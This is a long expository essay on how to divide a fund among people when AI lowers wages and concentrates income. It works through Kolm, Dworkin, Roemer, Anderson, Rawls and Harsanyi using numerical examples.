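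The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm suggested a compromise in which people share equally what they could earn in the first few hours of the day and keep the rest. If they share 4 hours, Ana owes €40 and Ben €20, and each gets back €30, so Ana pays a net €10. Sharing zero hours gives Varian's rule, and sharing 10 counts ability in full. A designer can therefore choose how much of people's talent to treat as common property, which at least makes the disagreement explicit.

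Any number of hours above zero partly brings back the original problem. Under the 4-hour rule, Ana must work at least one hour a day to pay the €10, even if she wants nothing for herself. Fleurbaey and Maniquet check whether a rule can leave somebody worse off than if they neither worked nor consumed. Among Kolm's rules, only Varian's version never does this.

### Egalitarian equivalence

In 1978 Pazner and Schmeidler proposed a different test, which compares each person's bundle with the same imaginary bundle rather than with other people's. A division is egalitarian-equivalent if there is a single income such that each person would be exactly as satisfied with that income and no work as they are with their actual bundle. The rule selects an efficient division with this property.

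For Ana and Ben, the imaginary income is €19.30. The rule gives them the bundles described earlier, in which Ana pays about €12 and neither envies the other. The table compares this rule with the others. Its last column uses the later wages of €1 and €0.50 and the fund of €150, with both out of work.

| Rule | Ana today | Ben today | Who envies | Consumption after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability counts in full | Works 6.25 hours, consumes €37.50 | Works 2.5 hours, consumes €37.50 | Ana | Ana €72.50, Ben €77.50 |
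| Kolm's rule, first 4 hours | Works 5.5 hours, consumes €45 | Works 4 hours, consumes €30 | Ben | Ana €74, Ben €76 |
| Ability left out | Works 5 hours, consumes €50 | Works 5 hours, consumes €25 | Ben | €75 each |
| Egalitarian equivalence | Works 5.6 hours, consumes €43.90 | Works 3.8 hours, consumes €31.10 | Nobody | €75 each |

Egalitarian equivalence looks best here because Ana and Ben have the same tastes. In the four-person example, which has no envy-free solution, it produces strange wages. The two workers produce €200 between them, and the imaginary income is €31.25, which is what each person who rests gets. The eager worker gets €25 more than those who rest, or €56.25, and the reluctant worker gets €50 more, or €81.25. The reluctant worker therefore earns €25 more than the eager one for identical work. If the fund relied on what people told it, they would soon exaggerate how much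 they disliked working.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet note this bias towards people who dislike work and show that a different comparison only changes who benefits. If the imaginary bundle were instead an income with a full day's work, both workers would get €68.75, which seems fairer. But of the two people who cannot work, the eager one would get €43.75 and the reluctant one €18.75, although neither works. Fleurbaey and Maniquet find it very strange to treat people differently because of their feelings about work they don't do.

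Despite the bias, the original version has the advantage that a change in people's abilities makes everybody better off or everybody worse off. This is valuable when AI is changing the worth of many skills at once. The rule also never leaves a talented person worse off than if they neither worked nor consumed. Fleurbaey and Maniquet prove that it is the only efficient rule that has the first property and also satisfies a stricter limit on what the talented must do for others, together with a technical condition. However, a government would need to know everyone's tastes and abilities to apply it.

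### Insurance against having little talent

Dworkin's solution was to keep talent out of the auction and let people insure against having too little of it. Nobody can buy such insurance in practice, because people already know roughly what they can earn by the time they are old enough to sign a contract. Dworkin therefore asks what they would have bought if they had not known. *How Much Redistribution Should There Be?* (Markovits 2003) sets out the scheme in detail. In this hypothetical market, people know what abilities they have and how wages vary across society, but not what their own abilities will earn. Everyone can buy the same policies at the same rates. Each policy specifies an income and pays the difference if the holder turns out to be unable to earn that much. People who turn out to be able to earn more pay the premiums.

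A government would then set taxes and benefits to match the insurance policy a representative person would choose. It could not ask each person what they would have bought, because people who lack a talent often lose the ambitions that go with it and so underestimate how much cover they would have wanted.

An example with ten people shows how this sets a payment. Seven can earn €30,000 a year, two can earn €60,000 and one, a surgeon, can earn €170,000, so the average is €50,000. Insuring everyone up to €50,000 would pay €20,000 to each of the seven, or €140,000 in all. Raising that sum would take everything the other three can earn above €50,000, including €120,000 from the surgeon. Markovits points out that, in general, insuring everyone up to the average takes everything that others can earn above it, and there is not enough money to insure everyone above the average.

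At that level, the surgeon must perform surgery full-time to have €50,000 left. If she would rather teach for €60,000, she still owes €120,000. Markovits argues that nobody would accept this risk for a moderately higher income if they turned out to be untalented, so everyone would insure for less than the average. Dworkin thought prudent people would buy enough cover for a decent standard of living.

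If the representative person chose €40,000, each of the seven would get €10,000. This would require €70,000, about 41% of what the other three can earn above €40,000. The surgeon would pay about €53,500 and keep €116,500, and each middle earner would pay about €8,200.

Even under this policy, the surgeon could not afford to teach if the premium depended on what she could earn, because she would keep only €6,500 of a teacher's salary. According to Brown, Dworkin expected people to prefer premiums that depend on actual earnings and take a larger share of higher earnings, much like a progressive income tax. At the same 41% rate, the surgeon could then teach, pay €8,200 and keep €51,800. But the insurer would be about €45,300 short, so it would have to raise its rates or reduce the €10,000 payments. Part of the cost of letting talented people choose their work therefore falls on the people the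 insurance was meant to protect.

Markovits adds that the safe level of cover falls further below the average when a few people earn far more than everyone else, partly because so few jobs pay such high wages. If AI greatly increases the earnings of a small number of people, this kind of insurance would therefore leave a wider gap between them and everyone else.

### Objections to hypothetical insurance

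Markovits concludes from these calculations that giving people an equal choice of insurance would not remove all the effects of luck, because they would deliberately leave some bad luck uninsured. In the example, those with little talent end up with €40,000 and the surgeon with €116,500, though nobody chose their talents. Many egalitarians want to remove the effects of luck completely while leaving people to live with their choices. A designer has to give up either the equal choice of insurance or the aim of removing luck, and Markovits would keep the equal choice.

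Brown objects that Dworkin protects the freedom of talented people and neglects everybody else's. Premiums depend on what people actually earn, but payouts depend on what they could earn. Suppose that Jane and John both insure an income at the 30th percentile, which 30% of people fall below. Jane turns out to be able to earn at the 80th percentile, so she can switch to easier work, pay a lower premium and still live decently. John can only just reach the 30th, so he gets nothing from the insurance, and if he works part-time or takes a job he prefers, his income falls below a decent level.

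Under Dworkin's rules, John would also have to show that he has looked for better-paid work without success or that he lacks the skills for it, and an insurer could insist that he retrain. Brown argues that people who thought properly about ending up like John would not choose such strict terms. The objection is especially relevant to workers displaced by AI. An official who decided in March that a translator could earn €35,000 as an editor might have to decide again in June, after the release of a better AI model.

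Another common objection is that a purchase nobody made cannot bind anyone. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) asks how insurance that a person never chose could turn their bad luck into the result of a gamble. Markovits reasonably replies that the imaginary market is a way of working out how much redistribution would give everyone an equal chance to protect themselves, not evidence that anyone consented. That amount can be a good standard for taxes even without a contract.

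Insurance is harder to reconcile with the envy test that Dworkin started from. Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* points out that a person who cannot work might receive a generous payment and still envy people who can, because workers have more money and the social benefits of a job. Dworkin's defenders can reply that equality concerns the risks people faced beforehand, so envy afterwards is not a sign of injustice. In Williams and Otsuka's *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Williams defends insurance along these lines against critics who want to eliminate envy once people have had good or bad luck. He also sees insurance as a way to decide how much help the unlucky should get without imposing unreasonable costs on everyone else.

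That defence is fairly convincing when the loser of the gamble has a modest but adequate income. It is much weaker when the payment does not cover basic needs, a possibility that Pomona College's 2023 notes also raise. If a typical person would insure against disability for €20,000 a year and someone's care costs €30,000, the scheme leaves them €10,000 short each year. Falling wages would not close this gap. With wages of €1 and €0.50 an hour, insuring Ben's talent up to the average would require a transfer of only €2.50 a day, but the care would still cost €30,000 unless AI also made it cheaper.

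## Compensating for circumstances but not for choices

Many people think a fair scheme should compensate people for bad luck but not for their own choices. Economists call this aim equality of opportunity, and John Roemer has turned it into a procedure that a government or a fund could follow. His procedure does not use Dworkin's imaginary insurance, which can give a disabled person less than a healthy one when people are only mildly averse to risk. In an example from Roemer and Trannoy (2013), *Equality of opportunity*, the insurance leaves the healthy person with two thirds of all wealth and the disabled person with one third.

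### Roemer's procedure

Roemer (2002) sets out the procedure in an article with the same title, *Equality of opportunity*. It has five steps.

1. Choose an outcome, such as income or life expectancy, and list the circumstances that affect it.
2. Sort people into types, so that everyone in a type has the same circumstances.
3. Rank the members of each type by effort.
4. Compare people who have the same rank in different types.
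5. Choose the policy that does best for the worst-off type at each rank, averaged over all the ranks.

Even a short list of circumstances produces many types. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer (2024) uses two categories each for sex, race, and rural or urban background, and four levels each for family income and IQ. These combine into 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 types, or about 8,000 people per type in a population of one million.

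Roemer ranks people within their type because circumstances affect how hard people try. Suppose effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 among people from advantaged homes, and from 0.25 to 1.25 among people from disadvantaged homes. An effort of 1.25 is at the top of the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one. Of two people with that effort, Roemer would say that the one from the disadvantaged home tried much harder. People don't choose the range of effort in their type, so they shouldn't lose out because of it.

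A fund does not have to observe effort to use this method. If everyone in a type faces the same policy, and more effort always brings a better outcome, then people's rank by income within their type is also their rank by effort. Let *v_t(π)* be the income of people at rank *π* in type *t*, where *π* runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Roemer's score for a policy is then

*∫₀¹ min_t v_t(π) dπ*

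The score is the average, over all ranks, of the lowest income that any type has at each rank. It gives complete priority to the worst-off type at each rank but does not penalize inequality between ranks, because Roemer attributes that inequality to effort.

The score can favour a policy that makes everyone in the disadvantaged type poorer. Suppose that there are two types, and that half of each makes little effort and the other half makes a lot. At present, the two halves of the disadvantaged type have incomes of €2,000 and €30,000, while those of the advantaged type have €20,000 and €26,000. The lowest incomes at the two ranks are €2,000 and €26,000, so the score is €14,000. A new policy would lower both incomes in the disadvantaged type by €1,000, to €1,000 and €29,000, and raise those in the advantaged type to €25,000 and €29,000. The lowest incomes at the two ranks would then be €1,000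 and €29,000, so the score would rise to €15,000.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet, who devised this example, explain that the score can count gains to people in the advantaged type if they have the lowest income at their rank. Roemer mentions the alternative of maximising the average income of the worst-off type. The new policy would lower that average from €16,000 to €15,000, so it would be worse by this measure. Roemer has no strong preference between the two formulas.

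### Why compensation and neutrality clash

Roemer's procedure follows the compensation principle, that equal effort should bring equal results. This principle doesn't specify how much more people should get for making more effort. One answer is the neutrality principle, that people in the same circumstances should receive the same transfer, whatever their effort. The fund then neither rewards nor penalises choices, and people keep whatever their extra effort earns. *Equality and responsibility*, an article on responsibility in economics and in theories of justice, finds that these two principles underlie many of the arguments in the field.

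Both principles sound reasonable, but a scheme usually cannot satisfy both. Suppose that people's income is their talent multiplied by their effort, and that each of these can be 1 or 3. Talent is a circumstance and effort is a choice. Four people, one for each combination, have these incomes:

| | Effort 1 | Effort 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Talent 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Talent 3 | 3 | 9 |

The two people who make little effort earn 1 and 3. To make them equally well off, the fund must give the less talented person 2 more than the more talented one. The two hard workers earn 3 and 9, so the less talented one must get 6 more. Under the neutrality principle, however, both less talented people must receive the same amount, and so must both more talented people. The difference between the two amounts cannot be both 2 and 6, whatever the size of the fund.

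The clash disappears if talent and effort each add separately to income. The incomes would then be 2, 4, 4 and 6, and talent would add 2 at either level of effort. A fund of 16 could give 5 to each less talented person and 3 to each more talented one. People who made little effort would end up with 7 and hard workers with 9, whatever their talent, so both principles would hold. Fleurbaey and Maniquet prove that when a transfer adds directly to income, the two principles are compatible only if income is the sum of a part due to talent and a part due to effort.

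Real earnings are closer to skill multiplied by effort. An extra hour of work brings Ella €30, but it would bring somebody with a less valuable skill perhaps €15. A critic of neutrality can therefore say that less talented people are unlucky twice, because they earn less to begin with and gain less from each extra hour. A defender can reply that people who choose to work long hours at a low wage knew what they would get, and that the fund should not pay them more for that choice.

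### Three ways to divide a fund of 16

A designer has to decide which principle to give up, and how much of it. *Redistribution and compensation* (Fleurbaey and Bossert, 1996) examines two kinds of rule for doing this. Conditional equality keeps neutrality by setting the shares that would give everyone the same income if they all made the same reference effort. The egalitarian-equivalent rule keeps compensation by giving each person the income they would earn with a common reference talent at their actual effort, plus an equal sum for all.

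The table lists the less talented people first, and within each pair, the one who makes less effort.

| Rule | Shares of the fund | Final incomes | Roemer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5, 7, 7, 13 | 6 |
| Conditional equality, reference effort 1 | 5, 5, 3, 3 | 6, 8, 6, 12 | 7 |
| Conditional equality, reference effort 3 | 7, 7, 1, 1 | 8, 10, 4, 10 | 7 |
| Egalitarian-equivalent, reference talent 1 | 6, 6, 4, 0 | 7, 9, 7, 9 | 8 |
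| Egalitarian-equivalent, reference talent 3 | 4, 8, 2, 2 | 5, 11, 5, 11 | 8 |

Equal shares are neutral but do nothing to compensate for talent. Conditional equality is also neutral, but it compensates fully only at the reference effort. With a reference effort of 1, the two people who make little effort each end up with 6, but the two hard workers have 8 and 12. With a reference effort of 3, the hard workers each have 10, but among those who make little effort, the less talented person has 8 and the more talented one has 4, so the less talented person is overcompensated.

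Both egalitarian-equivalent rules compensate fully, so talent makes no difference to anyone's final income. But they are not neutral. With a reference talent of 1, more talented people get 4 if they make little effort and nothing if they work hard.

### How much effort should pay

The reward for effort depends on the reference talent. Hard workers end up with 2 more than the others if it is 1 and 6 more if it is 3. Fleurbaey and Maniquet report a result by Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden that supports choosing the lowest talent. When talent and effort reinforce each other, as they do here, only this choice ensures that nobody loses when someone else works harder.

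To see why, suppose that one of the four people, the less talented one who makes little effort, decides to work hard, which adds 2 to total income. With a reference talent of 1, this person's final income rises by 2 and nobody else's changes. With a reference talent of 3, this person's final income rises by 5, and the other three lose 1 each to pay for the difference.

But a low reference talent weakens the most productive person's reward for effort. If the talented hard worker cut back to an effort of 1, total income would fall by 6. With a reference talent of 1, this person would lose only 3, and the other three would lose 1 each. With a reference talent of 3, this person would lose all 6.

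Both get 8 on Roemer's score, so it does not help a designer choose between them. Shares of 2, 10, 0 and 4 would also score 8, and would leave people who make little effort with 3 and hard workers with 13. When a given transfer raises income by the same amount whoever receives it, the highest possible score requires only that people who make the same effort have equal incomes. A fund that uses the score therefore needs a separate rule for how much extra income effort should bring.

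Neutrality can be weakened to apply to groups. Fleurbaey and Maniquet mention a condition that gives all the people who make the same effort, taken together, their proportional share of the fund, with no transfers between effort groups. In the example, each group would get 8. Full compensation then requires shares of 5, 7, 3 and 1, and final incomes of 6, 10, 6 and 10, which is the egalitarian-equivalent rule with a reference talent of 2. *Les théories de l’égalité des opportunités de Fleurbaey et de Roemer* also proposes a weaker principle, "reward on average", and shows that it is compatible with compensation in a quite general setting. This seems a sensible compromise for a designer who cares most about compensation but doesn't want the fund to favor either people who work a lot or people who work little.

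### Where choice ends and circumstance begins

So far the example has assumed that talent is luck and effort is choice. Philosophers disagree about what counts as luck and what counts as choice in practice. Roemer and Trannoy contrast Dworkin with the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Dworkin thought people were responsible for their preferences as long as they identified with them. Suppose a child grows up poor, goes to a bad school, comes to dislike education and later earns little. Dworkin would presumably hold the adult responsible for the low income, even though the dislike began with the school. Cohen would not, because the child's lack of resources caused the dislike.

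Roemer's ranking within types deals with part of this problem. If most children at the school leave early, a child who stays a year longer than the rest will rank high. But the method assumes that circumstances explain all the differences between types. In Roemer's example, Jack comes from a privileged background and Jill from a disadvantaged one, and both are at the 60th percentile of their types. Roemer counts their effort as equal even if Jack studied for many more hours. Jack may well object, and Roemer accepts that the comparison makes sense only if a causal theory explains why Jill's circumstances made studying harder.

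Differences within a type cause the opposite problem, because the procedure counts any difference not explained by the observed circumstances as effort. If the fund in the example could not observe talent, all four people would belong to one type, and every possible division of the 16 would score 8. The procedure would then give no reason to compensate anyone. Roemer acknowledges that leaving out circumstances makes his policies less generous to disadvantaged people than they should be. He also acknowledges that his method does not distinguish effort from luck, such as being in the right place at the right time.

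Roemer lets each society separate circumstances from choices according to its own view of responsibility. The Foundation for Law, Justice and Society's policy brief *How to Equalize Opportunities* (2009) adds that governments do not have to solve the problem of free will first. Roemer's approach is practical within one country, but people who share an international fund may have no common view to apply. It also means that a society that judges poor people harshly will treat them harshly in its policy.

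In his 2024 article, Roemer suggests an age of consent, perhaps 16, below which children are not responsible for what they do. Everything that happened to them before that age would then count as a circumstance. He recognises that this would have radical consequences for adults, because much of the difference in what people earn at 30 may already be predictable at 16.

Workers who lose their jobs to AI would be difficult to classify even with such a rule, because most chose their occupation as adults. Dworkin distinguished brute luck from option luck, which comes from a risk that a person "should have anticipated and might have declined", as *Egalitarianism, option luck* quotes him. A translator who trained in 2010 could hardly have anticipated the risk from today's AI models, but someone who begins the same training now can. The fund might therefore compensate the first translator and refuse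 the second, although both lose the same job. Dworkin acknowledged that the distinction may be a matter of degree. A fund that relied on it would need to decide when each occupation became an obvious risk, and applicants would have good reason to say that they had not anticipated it.

### People who choose badly

A scheme that compensates only for bad luck may abandon people who make a serious mistake. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, the philosopher Anderson (1999) gives the example of an uninsured driver who causes an accident by making an illegal turn. Under the strictest version of such a scheme, which she attributes to Eric Rakowski, doctors could justly leave the driver to die. If the driver survived but went blind, a post office could justly turn away their guide dog while admitting the dogs of people born blind.

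Careful people can suffer too. A parent who cannot afford every kind of insurance may reasonably drop some to buy food, and then fall ill. People who look after children or sick relatives may have little time to earn a wage, and a strict scheme would treat their poverty as a result of how they chose to live. Anderson thinks this is especially perverse because caring for dependants is often a moral duty, and everyone relies on someone to do it.

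Roemer's score can also favor harsh policies when the outcome is something other than income. In another of Fleurbaey and Maniquet's examples, a person's satisfaction is the sum of their money and their social background, multiplied by their effort. Background and effort are again 1 or 3, and the fund is again 16. If each person with a background of 1 gets 5 and each person with a background of 3 gets 3, the two people who make little effort have a satisfaction of 6 each and the two hard workers have 18 each, for a score of 12. If the hard workers instead get the whole fund, with 9 for the one with a background of 1 and 7 for the other, they have 30 each and the other two people have 1 and 3. The score rises to 15.5 because hard workers turn each unit of money into three units of satisfaction. But this policy does not compensate the people who make little effort for the difference in their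 backgrounds.

Anderson discusses two replies that the political theorist Amy Gutmann made to an earlier version of her argument. Supporters of compensation for bad luck can say that some outcomes are so terrible that nobody deserves them, however careless they have been. They can also defend compulsory insurance as a way for people to protect themselves from their own thoughtlessness, like seat belt laws. Anderson accepts the spirit of both replies but thinks they support guaranteeing everyone particular goods rather than compensating for luck. A careless driver may suffer more from the death of her son in the crash than from an untreated leg injury, but society owes her treatment for the injury and no payment for her grief.

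Anderson's own proposal, democratic equality, would guarantee all law-abiding citizens the conditions they need to live as equals throughout their lives and leave them responsible for everything else. A fund can offer a similar guarantee and still compensate for talent. In the four-person example, it could pay everyone 2 unconditionally and use the remaining 8 to compensate fully. This is the largest unconditional payment compatible with full compensation, and it leads to the egalitarian-equivalent rule with a reference talent of 3. But people who make little effort would then have a final income of only 5. With a reference talent of 1, the fund pays one person nothing, but nobody's final income is below 7. Anderson's argument supports the second arrangement, because people need a decent income more than a payment from the fund.

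### Does compensation demean the people it helps?

Anderson's best-known objection concerns people whom the scheme does help. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends letters with its payments. In one letter, the board tells recipients that their "talents are too meager to command much market value" and that more productive people will therefore share with them. In another, it consoles people too unattractive to find a partner. She thinks keeping the letters secret would not solve the problem, because the reason for the payment would still be that some people are inferior. She regards this as pity, which depends on comparing others with oneself, rather than compassion, which responds to suffering and ends when the suffering does.

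She adds that officials who decide how responsible people were for their own misfortunes must make intrusive judgments about their lives. Roemer answers that governments can choose policies that don't require such judgments. Suppose rich people get only cancer, while poor people get both cancer and tuberculosis. A health ministry can raise the life expectancy of the poor by spending more on tuberculosis, and doctors can treat everyone with the disease alike, without asking about their background or habits. If the ministry needs private information to set its budget, it can collect this from a small random sample of patients.

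This answers the complaint about intrusion fairly well when circumstances lead to visibly different needs, but a fund that pays out money has fewer ways to avoid asking personal questions. It could pay more to people from poor districts, or spend part of its money on schools there. Such rules are less insulting than scoring each person's talent, but also less accurate. Some people in poor districts are rich, and talented people in rich districts would receive the same as untalented ones.

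Roemer's answer also does not address the insult. A better reply may be that a low wage reflects what buyers happen to want, so it is little indication of a person's worth. A skilled translator whose income has collapsed because of AI is as skilled as before, and a letter that said so would not be humiliating. This reply works less well for someone who never had a marketable skill. It also does not work for payments that compensate people for their looks or personality, but a fund for sharing AI wealth does not need to make those.

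### Effort when paid work is scarce

Roemer's procedure is easiest to apply when effort shows up in earnings. If AI cut the four people's wages to a tenth, they would earn 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. Full compensation would require a gap of 0.2 between the people who make little effort and 0.6 between the hard workers. The two principles would still conflict, but these gaps would be small relative to a fund of 16. Equal shares would score 4.2 out of 4.4, compared with 6 out of 8 before. If AI instead doubled the output of only the talented people, the necessary gaps would grow to 5 and 15, and the conflict would become much worse.

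Scarce jobs also make income a poor measure of effort. Suppose that in a type of 100 people, 40 apply equally hard for five jobs and the other 60 do not apply. The five who are hired have the highest incomes, so Roemer's method ranks them as having tried hardest. The 35 unlucky applicants have the same income as the people who never applied, so the method gives them the same rank and counts their bad luck as a lack of effort. This error becomes more serious as jobs become scarcer and pay more relative to the alternative.

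A fund's administrators have no basis for rewarding effort they cannot observe. *Rawlsian equity* (2026) makes a related point about how an authority should assign objects to people, such as a flute that one person claims because she repaired it. If the authority can distinguish people only by what they want, it cannot reward what they have done, and only the idea of compensation still applies. In a fund for people without jobs, this would favour equal payments, with additions for observable disadvantages such as disability.

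The fund could instead count unpaid activities such as caring for relatives, studying and volunteering as effort. Paying people for them would answer part of Anderson's complaint about carers. She thinks a basic income could be much higher if able-bodied people had to do something socially useful in return, because it would not have to stay far below the lowest wage to keep people in work. That argument is weaker if machines produce most of the income, since the fund would then depend much less on people working.

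Someone would also have to decide which activities count. Caring for a parent surely would, but people would disagree about prayer, chess or surfing. *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Pluralism* (2024) discusses an ideal society that has a "plurality of values and goals", and an official list of worthwhile activities would work against that. Inspectors would also have to check whether people were really practising the piano, for example, which would bring back the intrusive judgments Anderson objects to.

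Roemer's procedure may still be useful for outcomes that do not depend on a job. In one of his examples, the outcome is life expectancy, the circumstance is parents' social class, and effort means exercising, eating well and not smoking. A fund could use the same procedure to divide its health spending between districts even if nobody there had paid work, though it would first have to decide how much living without a job affects people's habits.

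## Deciding how far the worst off come first

Roemer's procedure gives complete priority to the worst-off type at each level of effort. A fund that doesn't sort people by effort still has to decide how much weight to give gains for the worst off relative to gains for everyone else. There are five main rules for setting this weight.

- Greatest total: choose the arrangement in which people's wellbeing adds up to the most, whoever has it.
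- Guaranteed floor: let nobody fall below a set level, and above that level pursue some other aim, usually the greatest total.
- Weighted priority: add up wellbeing, but count a gain for more if the person who receives it is worse off.
- Maximin: make the worst-off position as good as possible.
- Leximin: do the same, but break ties by looking at the next worst-off position, and so on upward. If three people could have wellbeing of 4, 4 and 20 or of 4, 6 and 10, maximin is indifferent and leximin selects the second.

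Weighted priority comes in many strengths. A common version replaces each person's wellbeing *w* with the following quantity and then adds up the results:

*w^(1 − ε) ÷ (1 − ε)*

When *ε* is 1, the formula uses the logarithm of *w* instead. If *ε* is 0, the rule picks the greatest total. If *ε* is 1, a small gain counts twice as much for someone half as well off, and if *ε* is 2, it counts four times as much. As *ε* rises without limit, the rule approaches leximin.

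### When the rules agree and when they part

Suppose two people share a fund of 100 and have nothing else, and each person's wellbeing is the square root of their money. Extra money helps a person less the more they already have, so total wellbeing is greatest when each has 50. Maximin, leximin and weighted priority also give each person 50. The choice among these rules makes no difference when the fund is fixed and people benefit from money in the same way.

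Now suppose that one of them has a disability that makes money less useful to them. Wellbeing is √(*k* × money), where *k* is 1 for the first person and 0.5 for the disabled person. To maximize total wellbeing, the fund must give the disabled person 33.3, half as much as the other. To make the two equally well off, as maximin requires, it must give the disabled person 66.7, twice as much as the other.

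| Rule | Money for the disabled person | Disabled person's wellbeing | Other person's wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 33.3 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| Floor of 40 in money | 40 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12.2 |
| Weighted priority, *ε* = 1 | 50 | 5 | 7.1 | 12.1 |
| Weighted priority, *ε* = 5 | 61.4 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 11.8 |
| Maximin | 66.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 11.5 |

The economist Amartya Sen made this kind of case a standard objection to maximising the total. The disabled person would be worse off even with equal money, and maximising the total would give them less. A defender can reply that a disability often makes some spending more useful, as when a wheelchair lets somebody leave the house. In such cases, maximising the total favours the disabled person. But the reply doesn't apply to people who, like the person in the example, have a condition that makes everything they buy less useful.

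### Rawls's argument

The best-known argument for putting the worst off first comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). His difference principle allows some people better prospects than others only if this improves the prospects of the least advantaged. It applies only after a society has secured equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

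Rawls asks what principles people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own talents, class or aims in life. He accepts that maximin is usually a poor rule for decisions under uncertainty, but thinks it becomes reasonable under three conditions: people cannot estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can be sure of, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes. He thinks the choice of principles for a society comes close to meeting all three. The people behind the veil know almost nothing about their society, they are choosing for their descendants too, and a society that maximised total welfare might sacrifice some people's liberty for the benefit of others.

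This argument is weaker when the alternative is a guaranteed floor. A society with equal liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income has no intolerable positions, so the third condition fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls later accepted this and said that the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty could not by itself justify the difference principle. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) had already distinguished that rule from maximin as a standard of fairness, calling them "two very different things".

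Rawls's main argument against a floor was based on reciprocity, starting from an equal division of income and wealth. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) identifies this division as the benchmark in his later work. Under the difference principle, people never move ahead of this starting point at the expense of those with less, whereas a floor lets them do so as long as nobody falls below the minimum. Rawls feared that the poorest would then feel left out of society and withdraw from politics. That is partly a prediction about behaviour, and it may not hold for a floor that everybody receives as a right.

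### Harsanyi's reply

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached a different conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he argues that people behind the veil should assume they have an equal chance of being anybody. They would then choose the arrangement with the highest average wellbeing, which is also the highest total if the population is fixed.

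Suppose one scheme pays ten people €20,000 each, while another pays one of them €19,000 and the other nine €60,000 each. Maximin selects the first. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten would surely choose the second, which pays €55,900 on average and at worst leaves them with €1,000 less than the first.

Harsanyi compares maximin to keeping a bad job in New York rather than taking an excellent one in Chicago because the plane might crash. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. He argues that people who use maximin behind the veil in effect treat it as nearly certain that they will be the worst off, and that nothing justifies such a high probability.

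Rawls objects that people behind the veil have no evidence for any probabilities, including equal ones. Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If you can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins and getting $100 if the candidate loses, your choice shows which result you consider at least as likely. This is a good reason to think consistent people act as if they had probabilities, but it does not show that the probabilities should be equal. To argue that they should be, Harsanyi also relies on the moral principle that everybody's interests deserve the same weight.

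Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, seems right to trace the disagreement to different moral ideals rather than to a technical mistake on either side. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the result a standoff. It finds the argument for maximin uncompelling, but adds that the simple sum of wellbeing is only one of many things we might be morally required to maximise, and weighted priority is another.

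### When taking more leaves less to share

In the examples so far, the size of the fund was fixed. Suppose instead that companies would make €400 billion a year if the fund took nothing, but that owners invest less when it takes more. If it takes a share *t*, profits fall to 400(1 − *t*) billion, and the fund gets

*400t(1 − t)*

Suppose also that 100 million people live on the fund and one million people own the companies.

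| Share taken | Profits | Fund | Each recipient gets | Each owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | €300 billion | €75 billion | €750 | €225,000 |
| 50% | €200 billion | €100 billion | €1,000 | €100,000 |
| 75% | €100 billion | €75 billion | €750 | €25,000 |

Under maximin, owners give up 50% and no more, because taking more would make the recipients poorer. Each owner still has a hundred times as much as each recipient. Rawls allows such inequality only when reducing it would make the worst off poorer.

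If wellbeing is the square root of money, total wellbeing is greatest at a share of about 45%. Each recipient then gets €990 and each owner keeps about €121,000. This fits Harsanyi's expectation that the best top tax rate would be somewhat higher under maximin than under his own rule, but perhaps not by much. He recommends maximin as an approximation in tax policy because it requires less information about how much people benefit from money. But the two rules lead to similar shares here only because recipients far outnumber owners. With one recipient for every owner, total wellbeing would be greatest at a share of only about 15%.

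Recipients get €750 whether the fund takes 25% or 75%. Leximin ranks 25% higher, because the owners are better off and nobody is worse off. Rawls leans towards 75%. At 25%, the poor would gain if the rich had less, which he calls unjust. He considers this a greater fault than leaving the rich with so little that the poor would gain if the rich had more, as they would at 75%. In practice nobody knows exactly which share would raise the most money, so a designer has to decide whether taking too little or too much would be worse.

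### Could one person absorb everything?

Harsanyi's strongest objection to maximin is that it gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, even when that person gains almost nothing. He imagines a very expensive treatment that would slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person. Society could pay for it only by denying others a higher education. As he reads the difference principle, it would require the treatment no matter how many people lost their education.

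The square-root formula shows how far this can go. Suppose 1,001 people share a fund of 100,100. For a thousand of them *k* is 1, but one person has an illness that reduces it to a millionth. With equal shares of 100, the thousand have a wellbeing of 10 each and the ill person has 0.01. Maximin gives the ill person 100,000 and each of the others 0.1. Everyone's wellbeing is then about 0.3, so compared with equal shares, the ill person gains about 0.3 and each of the others loses about 9.7.

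Rawls considers a similar objection, that the justice of giving the rich another billion dollars could depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. He replies that such cases will not arise in a society that also has equal liberties and fair opportunities. The rich would earn more only to cover the cost of training, for example, and competition from other educated people would keep narrowing the gap. His reply is plausible where high incomes come from scarce skills, but much less so in the economy that Growiec and colleagues describe. Most income there comes from owning machines, so educating more people would not make the owners poorer.

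Rawls also replies that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for judging the basic institutions of a society, not how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi calls this defence "singularly inept". He points out that a country has to decide whether medical staff should give priority to the patients they can help most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that this decision may affect several hundred thousand people.

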